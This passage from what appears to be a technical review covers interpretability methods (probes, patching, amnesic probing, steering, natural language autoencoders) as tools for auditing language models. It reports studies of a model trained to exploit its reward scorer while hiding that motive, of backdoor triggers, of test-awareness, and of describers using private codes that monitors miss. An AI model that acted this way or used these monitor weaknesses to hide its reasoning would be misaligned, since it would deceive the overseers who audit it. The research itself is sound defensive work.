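The number of cases such a channel can distinguish grows quickly. If a profile has ten sentences, each with two equally natural wordings, the choices can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Tennenholtz and colleagues reward their encoder for good recommendations as well as for correct answers. Like joint training in a concept bottleneck model, this rewards the encoder for passing on any information that helps with the task.

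The leakage studies above measured numerical concept scores, so their figures don't indicate how much information trained summaries carry in their phrasing. The results with human readers and a separate language model don't show this either, because both test whether the profile is useful to an outside reader.

One test for it would be to have a separate model reword each summary without changing its meaning, then give the new version to the original reader. In the toy example, randomizing the order of the two facts would reduce the reader's accuracy about the box from 100% to 50% without changing its answers about the door and the lamp. A drop in performance on a real task would be harder to interpret, because rewording can also remove details that the summary stated openly. The experimenter would have to check that an outside reader gets the same answers from both versions.

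## Does the model use the information its answers report?

Information can be easy to decode from a network's activations and still have no effect on its output. Huang and Chang (2025) found a clear case of this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in pictures of one to ten shapes until it always gave the right number. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. It also computes one for an extra position, called CLS, which collects information from the patches and supplies the answer.

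Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single activation. They also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes. For example, they ran the network on a picture of two objects and on the same picture with one object erased. They then copied the activation at the remaining object's position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from 1 to 2, that activation affects the count.

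In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the activation over a single object more than 90% of the time, but patching that activation had no effect. In the middle layers, patching it flipped the answer, even though the probes were much less accurate. For the CLS token, probes were over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching had an effect only in the last few layers.

Their tentative explanation is that the middle layers are still passing information from the objects to CLS, so new information can override a patched CLS activation. By the last layers, CLS already encodes an answer and receives nothing more from the objects. The objects' activations still contain the count, but nothing later in the network depends on it.

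Patching alone can also mislead. When a model was shown a picture of three objects, patching one middle-layer activation raised its answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the activation affected the answer without holding the correct total.

Probe accuracy may not help researchers choose which layers to examine. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was always right at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although changing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5.

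### Answers on the path to the output, and answers to one side

A concept bottleneck model calculates its output from its answers, so a user can change an answer and see whether the output changes. Some answers may not affect the output, because the second part of the model can give them a weight of zero. In the clothing model from Kalampalikis and colleagues, "T-shirt" depends only on "tops", so a user who doubts a "T-shirt" output knows to check that answer first. If the designer adds a side channel, the output can also depend on information that bypasses the answers, so correcting an answer may not change it.

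The model under study never receives an activation oracle's answers, so it would behave the same if nobody had asked the question. To test whether the model uses the information those answers report, researchers have to change the activation itself.

With descriptive history representations, the recommender learns about the user's history only from a written summary. It doesn't receive the answerer's answers, so those answers aren't a bottleneck. A correct answer about westerns shows that the answerer could get that information from the summary, but the recommender may be relying on a different sentence.

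### Changing an answer in a concept bottleneck

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model and record its answers and output.
2. Replace one answer with the correct one, or with its opposite, and leave the others alone.
3. Recalculate the output from the edited answers.
4. Check whether the output changed as the meaning of the answer would lead us to expect.

The second step is difficult because many models pass on a raw score that can be any number, so complete certainty would correspond to an infinite score. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which sets "yes" to the 95th percentile of the model's normal scores and "no" to the 5th. They object that this ignores how the scores are distributed for each true answer.

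Leakage can make this test misleading. In the toy model, the door score is 0.9 or 0.8 for an open door and 0.1 or 0.2 for a closed one, with the more extreme score in each pair when the box is full. Suppose the model outputs whether the box is full, based on how extreme the door score is. When the door is open and the box is empty, the score is 0.8 and the output is "empty". If a user changes the door answer to "no", the score is set to the 5th percentile, 0.1, and the output switches to "full", although the edit was only supposed to close the door. The user might conclude that the output depends on whether the door is open, when it depends on information about the box that leaked into the door score.

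Parisini and colleagues measured this effect by giving true concepts to pairs of similarly accurate models and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of a second part trained on true concepts from the start. On an artificial dataset, one model passed on probabilities and the other raw scores, and they predicted 99.3% and 99.5% of concepts correctly. When given the true concepts, the model using probabilities lost no accuracy relative to this baseline, while the one using raw scores fell 30 percentage points below it. On pictures of simple flat shapes, a model trained with less weight on the concepts fell 14 points below the baseline, while the other model in the pair lost no accuracy.

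If replacing a model's answers with correct ones makes its output worse, the model must have been using something besides the meaning of its answers. Good results are less conclusive, and Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can pass this test and still leak. An edit may also have no effect because another score carries the same information. If the lamp score carries information about the door, flipping the door answer may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that answer.

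Almudévar and colleagues tested how correcting a model's concepts affected its errors on photographs of birds, animals and everyday objects. Correcting more concepts sometimes led standard models to make more errors. Models trained with a penalty on extra information benefited more from the corrections, especially when the penalty was strong and most concepts were corrected.

### Removing information from a vector

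When the answers are off to one side, researchers can remove the relevant information from the activation and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this test for BERT, a language model that predicts words. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
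2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.

To remove a direction w of length 1 from an activation h, one calculates

h′ = h − (w · h)w

In the toy room, suppose the representation is (D + L, D − L), where D is 1 for an open door and L is 1 for a lit lamp. The door's direction is (1, 1), divided by √2 to give it length 1. Removing this direction changes (2, 0), the code for an open door and a lit lamp, to (1, −1), the code for a closed door and a lit lamp. Similarly, it changes (1, 1), the code for an open door and an unlit lamp, to (0, 0), the code for a closed door and an unlit lamp. The edited vectors still encode whether the lamp is lit,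 but not whether the door is open.

Elazar and colleagues found information in BERT's activations that its word predictions hardly depend on. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, but removing information about broad parts of speech reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Accuracy before removal was high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by about one point. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the end.

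Removing anything from a vector can hurt the network's performance, so the method includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the correct labels back to the network and retrains its last part, to test whether the missing property explains the drop in performance.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the tests with the original removal method and two newer ones, and showed how much the results depend on the first control. Mean projection, one of the newer methods, removes only one direction per category, which runs from the average of all other activations to the average for that category. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

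| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so its results don't show that BERT uses either property. It had removed more than 700 directions each time, and BERT's activations have only 768 entries. Mean projection removed 41 and 45 directions. Removing that many random directions did almost no harm, so the drops to 79.5% and 65.4% are good evidence that BERT uses these properties, though it depends on them far less than the original figures suggested. The third method, LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could find, caused even smaller drops of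 7, 23 and 4 points. The data for phrase boundaries was not available, so that result still depends on the original method.

Even a perfect linear removal can leave information that a more flexible part of the network could use. If the output then stays the same, the removal may simply have been incomplete. Researchers therefore ask whether an edit is complete, meaning it changes all the information about the target property, and selective, meaning it leaves everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off between the two in every leading method it tested. Changing a property to a different value was more reliable than removing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) also scores edits this way:

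reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with perfect completeness and a selectivity of 0.5 scores only 0.67.

Removal can also test whether a probe and a model rely on the same parts of an activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma 2, which they had told to answer factual questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

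Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score than the shared ones did. The shared features were likely to affect the answers more, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. On statements not used to select the features, the gap was smaller, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Even so, the low figures for the probe-only features are grounds for caution about using a probe's weights to infer why a model gives its answers.

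### Pushing an activation towards a different answer

A trained answerer can also show researchers how to change an activation. In this technique, called steering, they choose the answer they want and calculate which small change to the activation would make it more likely:

new activation = a + step size × gradient of log P(answer | a, question)

The gradient is the direction in which the answer's probability rises fastest. In the toy room with representation (D + L, D − L), if the answerer computes the door's state as half the sum of the two numbers, the gradient points along (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to (1, −1), the code for a closed door and a lit lamp, gives (2, 0), the code for an open door and a lit lamp. If the network then behaves as though the door were open, it uses the door information.

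Pan and colleagues introduced this form of steering with LatentQA. In one test, they tried to reduce a model's preference for stereotypes, which they measured with pairs of sentences, such as one that calls people in trailer parks alcoholics and one that says the same of people in mansions. The original model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 64.3% of pairs, and the steered model in 60.9%. Asking the model to be unbiased raised the figure to 67.9%. Training on preferred sentences from a similar dataset reduced it to 61.7%, which is within the margin of error of the steering result. Steering used only a description of the desired behaviour and ordinary instructions, not examples of biased and unbiased sentences.

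Pan and colleagues steer a model by passing the gradient on to its weights, which retrains the model rather than editing one of its activations. They see successful steering as evidence that the answerer reads concepts correctly. The result shows that the answerer can guide training towards a described behaviour, but not that the original model was using the information the answerer reported, because training can also teach a model to use information it previously ignored.

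A more direct test would keep the weights frozen, edit one activation and compare the effect with that of a random edit of the same size. Researchers would have to check the model's behaviour as well as the answerer's new reply, because that reply may depend on a value in the activation that doesn't affect what the model does.

### Edits that produce activations the model never meets

A push can also produce a representation that no real input would. In the toy room, adding (2, 2) to (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which no room produces. The network's response to (3, 1) may reveal little about how it handles real rooms.

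Smaller edits can cause this problem too. Suppose a network's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though both numbers are normal on their own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping entries this way will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any shape of normal region. They also measured shifts away from normal activations in three popular editing methods. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate parts of the network that normal inputs never use, which may produce the output the researcher predicted.

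Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such false successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model should continue with "he". Some edits activated the pathways. Liu and Chen could tell whether an edit had succeeded because of the pathways by switching them off and repeating the edit.

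Checking whether the edited activation looked normal did not reveal which edits worked through the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, so these edits tended to look more normal than the others. Forcing later parts of the network back into their usual range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better. This check had an AUROC of at least 0.82 when individual units had left that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

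Methods that search for an effective edit were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. When the pathways were detectable in individual units, they accounted for 81–100% of one such method's successes on the pronoun task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units leaving their usual range. In a test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but only when the search excluded the directions that normally carry the relevant information. Steering through an answerer also searches for any change that produces the desired answer, so it needs the same checks.

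### Changing one preference in a written summary

A researcher can test a text summary by editing its words. If a profile says that a user prefers westerns to musicals, the researcher reverses that preference, leaves the rest unchanged and gives the new profile to the recommender. Suppose the recommender chose a western over a musical 80% of the time with the original profile. If it does so 20% of the time with the new one, its choice follows the stated preference. If it still does so 78% of the time, it must be relying on something else.

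The edited profile may contradict itself, for example by saying that the user dislikes westerns and then praising three of them. The researcher would have to change those sentences too, or the recommender might reasonably give them more weight than the edited one. As a control, the researcher can reword the original preference without changing its meaning. If that changes the recommendations as much as reversing the preference does, the recommender is responding to the wording, perhaps because it has learned a private code.

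It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a trained user profile. The closest result comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who found that an agent almost never completed cleaning tasks once they removed certain written fields. Changing "clean" to "dirty" in those fields would test whether the agent acts on their content.

In principle, researchers could edit activations in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one describes an activation in text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation similar to the original. A researcher could therefore change one sentence of the description, rebuild the activation and insert it into the model. Because rebuilding is imperfect,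 a fair test would compare the edited activation with one rebuilt from the unedited description.

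## What does a question set leave out?

Suppose the question set for the toy room asks only whether the door is open and whether the lamp is on. Telling eight equally likely rooms apart takes three bits, and two yes/no answers supply only two bits. Each pair of answers therefore fits two rooms, one with a full box and one with an empty box. An answerer can get both questions right every time, but its perfect score does not show that the box exists.

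Two differently worded questions would not solve this, because two yes/no answers have only four combinations. With longer lists, the number of questions is rarely the limit. The 29 questions in the brain study could in principle distinguish more than 500 million texts. The subjects of the questions matter more, since even a hundred questions about the door would not cover the box.

A question set can be sufficient for one task but leave out the only fact that matters for another. For example, the door and lamp questions are enough to predict whether someone can read in the room, but not whether a coat will fit in the box.

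User profiles have the same limitation. Tennenholtz and colleagues list "How likely is the user to abandon the session?" among the questions a profile should answer. But in training, they asked only for rankings of item pairs and, on Amazon, for reviews. A profile could be enough to answer those questions without recording that the user gives up after three bad suggestions. They acknowledge that the choice of questions determines which nuances a profile captures.

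### Questions that fail in themselves

A question in the set may fail to measure what its writer intended. When Benara and colleagues tested language models on "Is the input about math research?", the models scored near chance. The texts the models misjudged, from fields such as chemistry, usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistical analysis. The labels treat "math research" as research into mathematics, but the phrase can also mean research that uses a lot of mathematics, and the models' answers fit that reading.

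Benara and colleagues blame the task's difficulty and the lack of prompts tailored to it. A clearer question might be "Is the aim of this research to discover or prove something in mathematics?"

Wording also affects answers about activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own activation oracles. They found that simple rewordings, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

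The "why" version also assumes that the activation records a reason. "Is the lamp in the corner on?" assumes that there is a lamp in the corner. If there isn't, "no" is misleading, because the reader will picture an unlit lamp. An answerer that must always reply can't reject the assumption. In a test case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up and unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name. Designers can reduce this problem by allowing the answer "does not apply", or by asking whether there is a lamp before asking whether it is on.

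A network may respond to a concept that people have never needed to name, such as a mixture of layout, tone and topic. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that a method with a fixed inventory, such as a probe with preset classes, can't express concepts outside it. Free-form questions can use a whole language, but someone still has to think of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't verbalise some of its own information. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger that sets off its hidden behaviour, even if other techniques can detect that trigger in its activations.

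### Looking for the missing question

Suppose a delivery robot stops in a room only when the door is open and the box is full. We try to predict its stops from answers to questions about the door and the lamp. We are always right when the door is closed. When it is open, the robot stops half the time and knowing about the lamp doesn't help, so all our errors come from these rooms, and our overall accuracy is 75%.

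Benara and colleagues suggest using such errors to find new questions. A language model would summarise the examples with the highest prediction error and write questions about them, and the process could repeat. Comparing the open-door rooms where the robot stopped with those where it didn't would soon draw attention to the box. But in the brain study, the questions came from six prompts written in advance, so its results don't show how much this method would add.

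Errors alone don't prove that a question is missing, because the outcome may be partly random. Testing a predictor that uses the full latent vector helps to separate the two explanations. If it is right 100% of the time, the vector must contain something relevant that the two answers omit.

In the brain study, the full question set did somewhat worse than the best LLaMA embedding, which suggests that the questions missed something. But the question set beat BERT, so a comparison with BERT alone would have shown no gap. A gap can also come from wrong answers, or from forcing a matter of degree into a yes or no. It would be more informative to compare a predictor that has both the answers and the embedding with one that has only the answers.

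Both methods search for questions that help predict an outcome someone has chosen to measure. If nobody records where the robot stops, neither method will find a question about the box.

An adversarial question generator could search more widely. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose training one but leave it to future work. Adversarial training would normally reward the generator for questions the answerer gets wrong, which would push the encoder to include the missing facts in its summary. In the toy room, the generator might soon produce a question about the box, but it might also produce one about how many screws hold the hinges. This reward doesn't distinguish important facts from trivial ones, so the designer would still have to decide which failures matter.

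### Describing an activation without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no specific question, because its describer learns to write text from which its reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed their version at Anthropic, and the researcher Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a similar design. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers run text through the model under study and record an activation h at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
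2. The describer, which starts as a copy of that model, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages, z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer where h was recorded, reads z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖², serves as the error for both models. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's output closer to h, and reinforcement learning makes the describer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

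The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A question set has no such built-in measure of what it omits. But FVE depends on how much each part of the activation varies, which may have little to do with that part's importance. Suppose the toy network's representation is (10D, 10L, B), where D, L and B are 1 if the door is open, the lamp is on and the box is full, and 0 otherwise. The three entries have variances of 25, 25 and 0.25. Without the rescaling that real NLAs apply, a description that covers the door and lamp but omits the box can have an FVE of 1 − 0.25 ÷ 50.25 = 0.995.

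The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is readable, and in early experiments some describers produced garbled text even as their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the describer for drifting too far from that starting point. The summaries list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words. An NLA therefore still depends partly on a question, because its descriptions begin as answers to "What matters here for predicting what comes next?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

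### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the Russian reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Across five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and hardly ever named another. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

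An auditor would have had little reason to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. A "yes" would also have been weaker evidence, because an oracle's answer could have come from the question rather than from the model's representations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to hide this motive. AI investigators with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, and descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention the motive. The describer had started as a copy of the trained model, so some of its descriptions may have come from what it had already learned.

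To test whether the model uses what a description reports, the researchers edited some descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's original activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt promised a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

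Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. The state might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit could work in either case.

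They raise a similar objection to the evidence that NLAs detect when a model suspects a test. For 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, but the rate would also fall if the descriptions reflected a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts.

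The details in the descriptions are often wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also right more often than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to find hypotheses and check them with other methods.

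### The right activation, the wrong claim

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a true description of an activation can be distinguished from a slightly false one. The test used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. The NLA's reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation was judged to be the true one. This should favour the NLA, because a human reader would not have the activation or have trained with the describer.

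The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, eight for each original. They won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with altered versions of themselves, in which another language model had changed one, two or four claims. Guessing would win 50%. When a single claim was changed, the originals won 60%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%.

Rewording the text increased the reconstructor's error more than making a claim false did. A false change, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" and leaving everything else the same, increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

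A private code between describer and reconstructor doesn't seem to explain the result. When an outside model reworded the descriptions, the median change in the rebuilt vector was only 2.1% of the change caused by switching to another conversation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French had little effect on reconstruction.

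Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, which may be the weakest part of the test. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had an AI judge check claims from a released NLA for the same model against the source texts, and it found 92.6% of them unsupported or contradicted. If the describer was already wrong about "trademark", then "copyright" may be no worse, and we should expect a result near 50%. The 60% may partly reflect errors in the original descriptions as well as the reconstructor's inability to detect new ones.

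The altered claims were also all about the conversation's content, which an auditor could check by reading the conversation. The test doesn't cover claims about a model's plans or intentions, where an NLA would be most useful.

### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

The training error compares the rebuilt vector with one real activation, but never a true description with a false one. Descriptions of different conversations differ in many places, so the reconstructor maps them to vectors that are far apart, but it maps two descriptions that differ in one word to nearly the same vector.

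The angles make this clearer. In Denamganaï's data, the rebuilt vector typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. A one-word edit moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the direction of the miss. For a move at exactly right angles, the new error is given by

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which makes the new error about 22.06 degrees. Choosing the right word therefore improves the result by only about 0.06 degrees. Using another conversation's description adds nearly 24 degrees, so training strongly rewards the describer for avoiding that mistake.

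Dingeto (2026) found similar insensitivity in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The test can miss claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist.

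Reconstruction accuracy depends partly on whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims reduced it more on average than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. But poor descriptions can still score well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) compared NLAs that started from plausible and implausible descriptions, where an implausible one might say that a baking recipe is about dogs. Both kinds reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although their descriptions differed in plausibility.

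The describer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which the describer uses false words that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. This happened in all five standard training runs in a small artificial setting where Dingeto knew every fact. Most of the benefit disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a passport number can identify a person without describing them.

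### Rewarding more of the information

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of true information that the usual reward ignores.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "It points left or right" rules out two of the four directions, so it provides one bit. But left and right cancel out, so their average is zero, which is also the average of all four directions. For vectors of length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

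2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. This is 2 both with and without the description, so the describer earns nothing for the bit.

Flow-NLA, their alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it must denoise using the description. If the true direction is right and the noise pushes the copy upwards, the copy alone may fit "right" and "up" equally well. The description rules out "up", so the reconstructor can choose "right". With an ideal reconstructor, the benefit summed over different amounts of noise gives this description a reward of about one bit.

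The table compares the two methods. "Unsupported" is the percentage of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. "Useful" is how often another language model correctly answered questions about features of the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

| Model | Unsupported, standard NLA | Unsupported, Flow-NLA | Useful, standard NLA | Useful, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
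| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims and is about as useful for these questions, but most of its claims are still unsupported. Its reward depends on predicting the activation, so a false phrase can still earn credit if it helps the prediction. The judge is given only the text, so it may count a correct claim about the model's internal processing as unsupported.

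### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors while the model is training. They have to read chosen facts from one of its activations, and their errors count towards the total:

total loss = language-model loss + w × predictors' loss

The weight w sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. The linear predictors only help with training. Dingeto trains new probes and a new NLA to check the result.

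The facts chosen for Pythia-160M, a small language model, were whether particular words had recently appeared in the text. When a new describer claimed that one of these words was present, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP. A new probe was more reliable than the description. It separated the describer's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

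When an adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. The adversary could edit only the text, not the activation that the probe reads.

These benefits apply only to facts the designer chose in advance, so RECAP brings back the problem of choosing questions. For words left out of the training targets, the probe's AUROC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. RECAP also can't be applied to a finished model without further training, and the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps if later training omits the predictors.

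### Testing NLAs on an auditor's problems

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested how well NLAs find information an auditor might want. They studied Qwen3-8B, asking it to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author, with 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself.

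The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen's answers to direct questions did not reliably include. The test is less useful for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions would add less.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the describer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a condensed version of the activations at earlier positions. These changes helped on several tests. For example, reading more layers made it easier to recover some secret words that were clearer in early layers.

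To reduce false claims, they had another language model check the descriptions and reward accuracy. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about an event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the accuracy reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a final 50 rounds, after 500 ordinary ones, made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

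Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help to rebuild the activation may crowd out details more useful to an auditor.

In another test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from an NLA description whether the hint had caused the error. Neither longer training nor the new designs improved the results much. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, a better describer would not help, and an auditor would have to remove the hint and run the model again.
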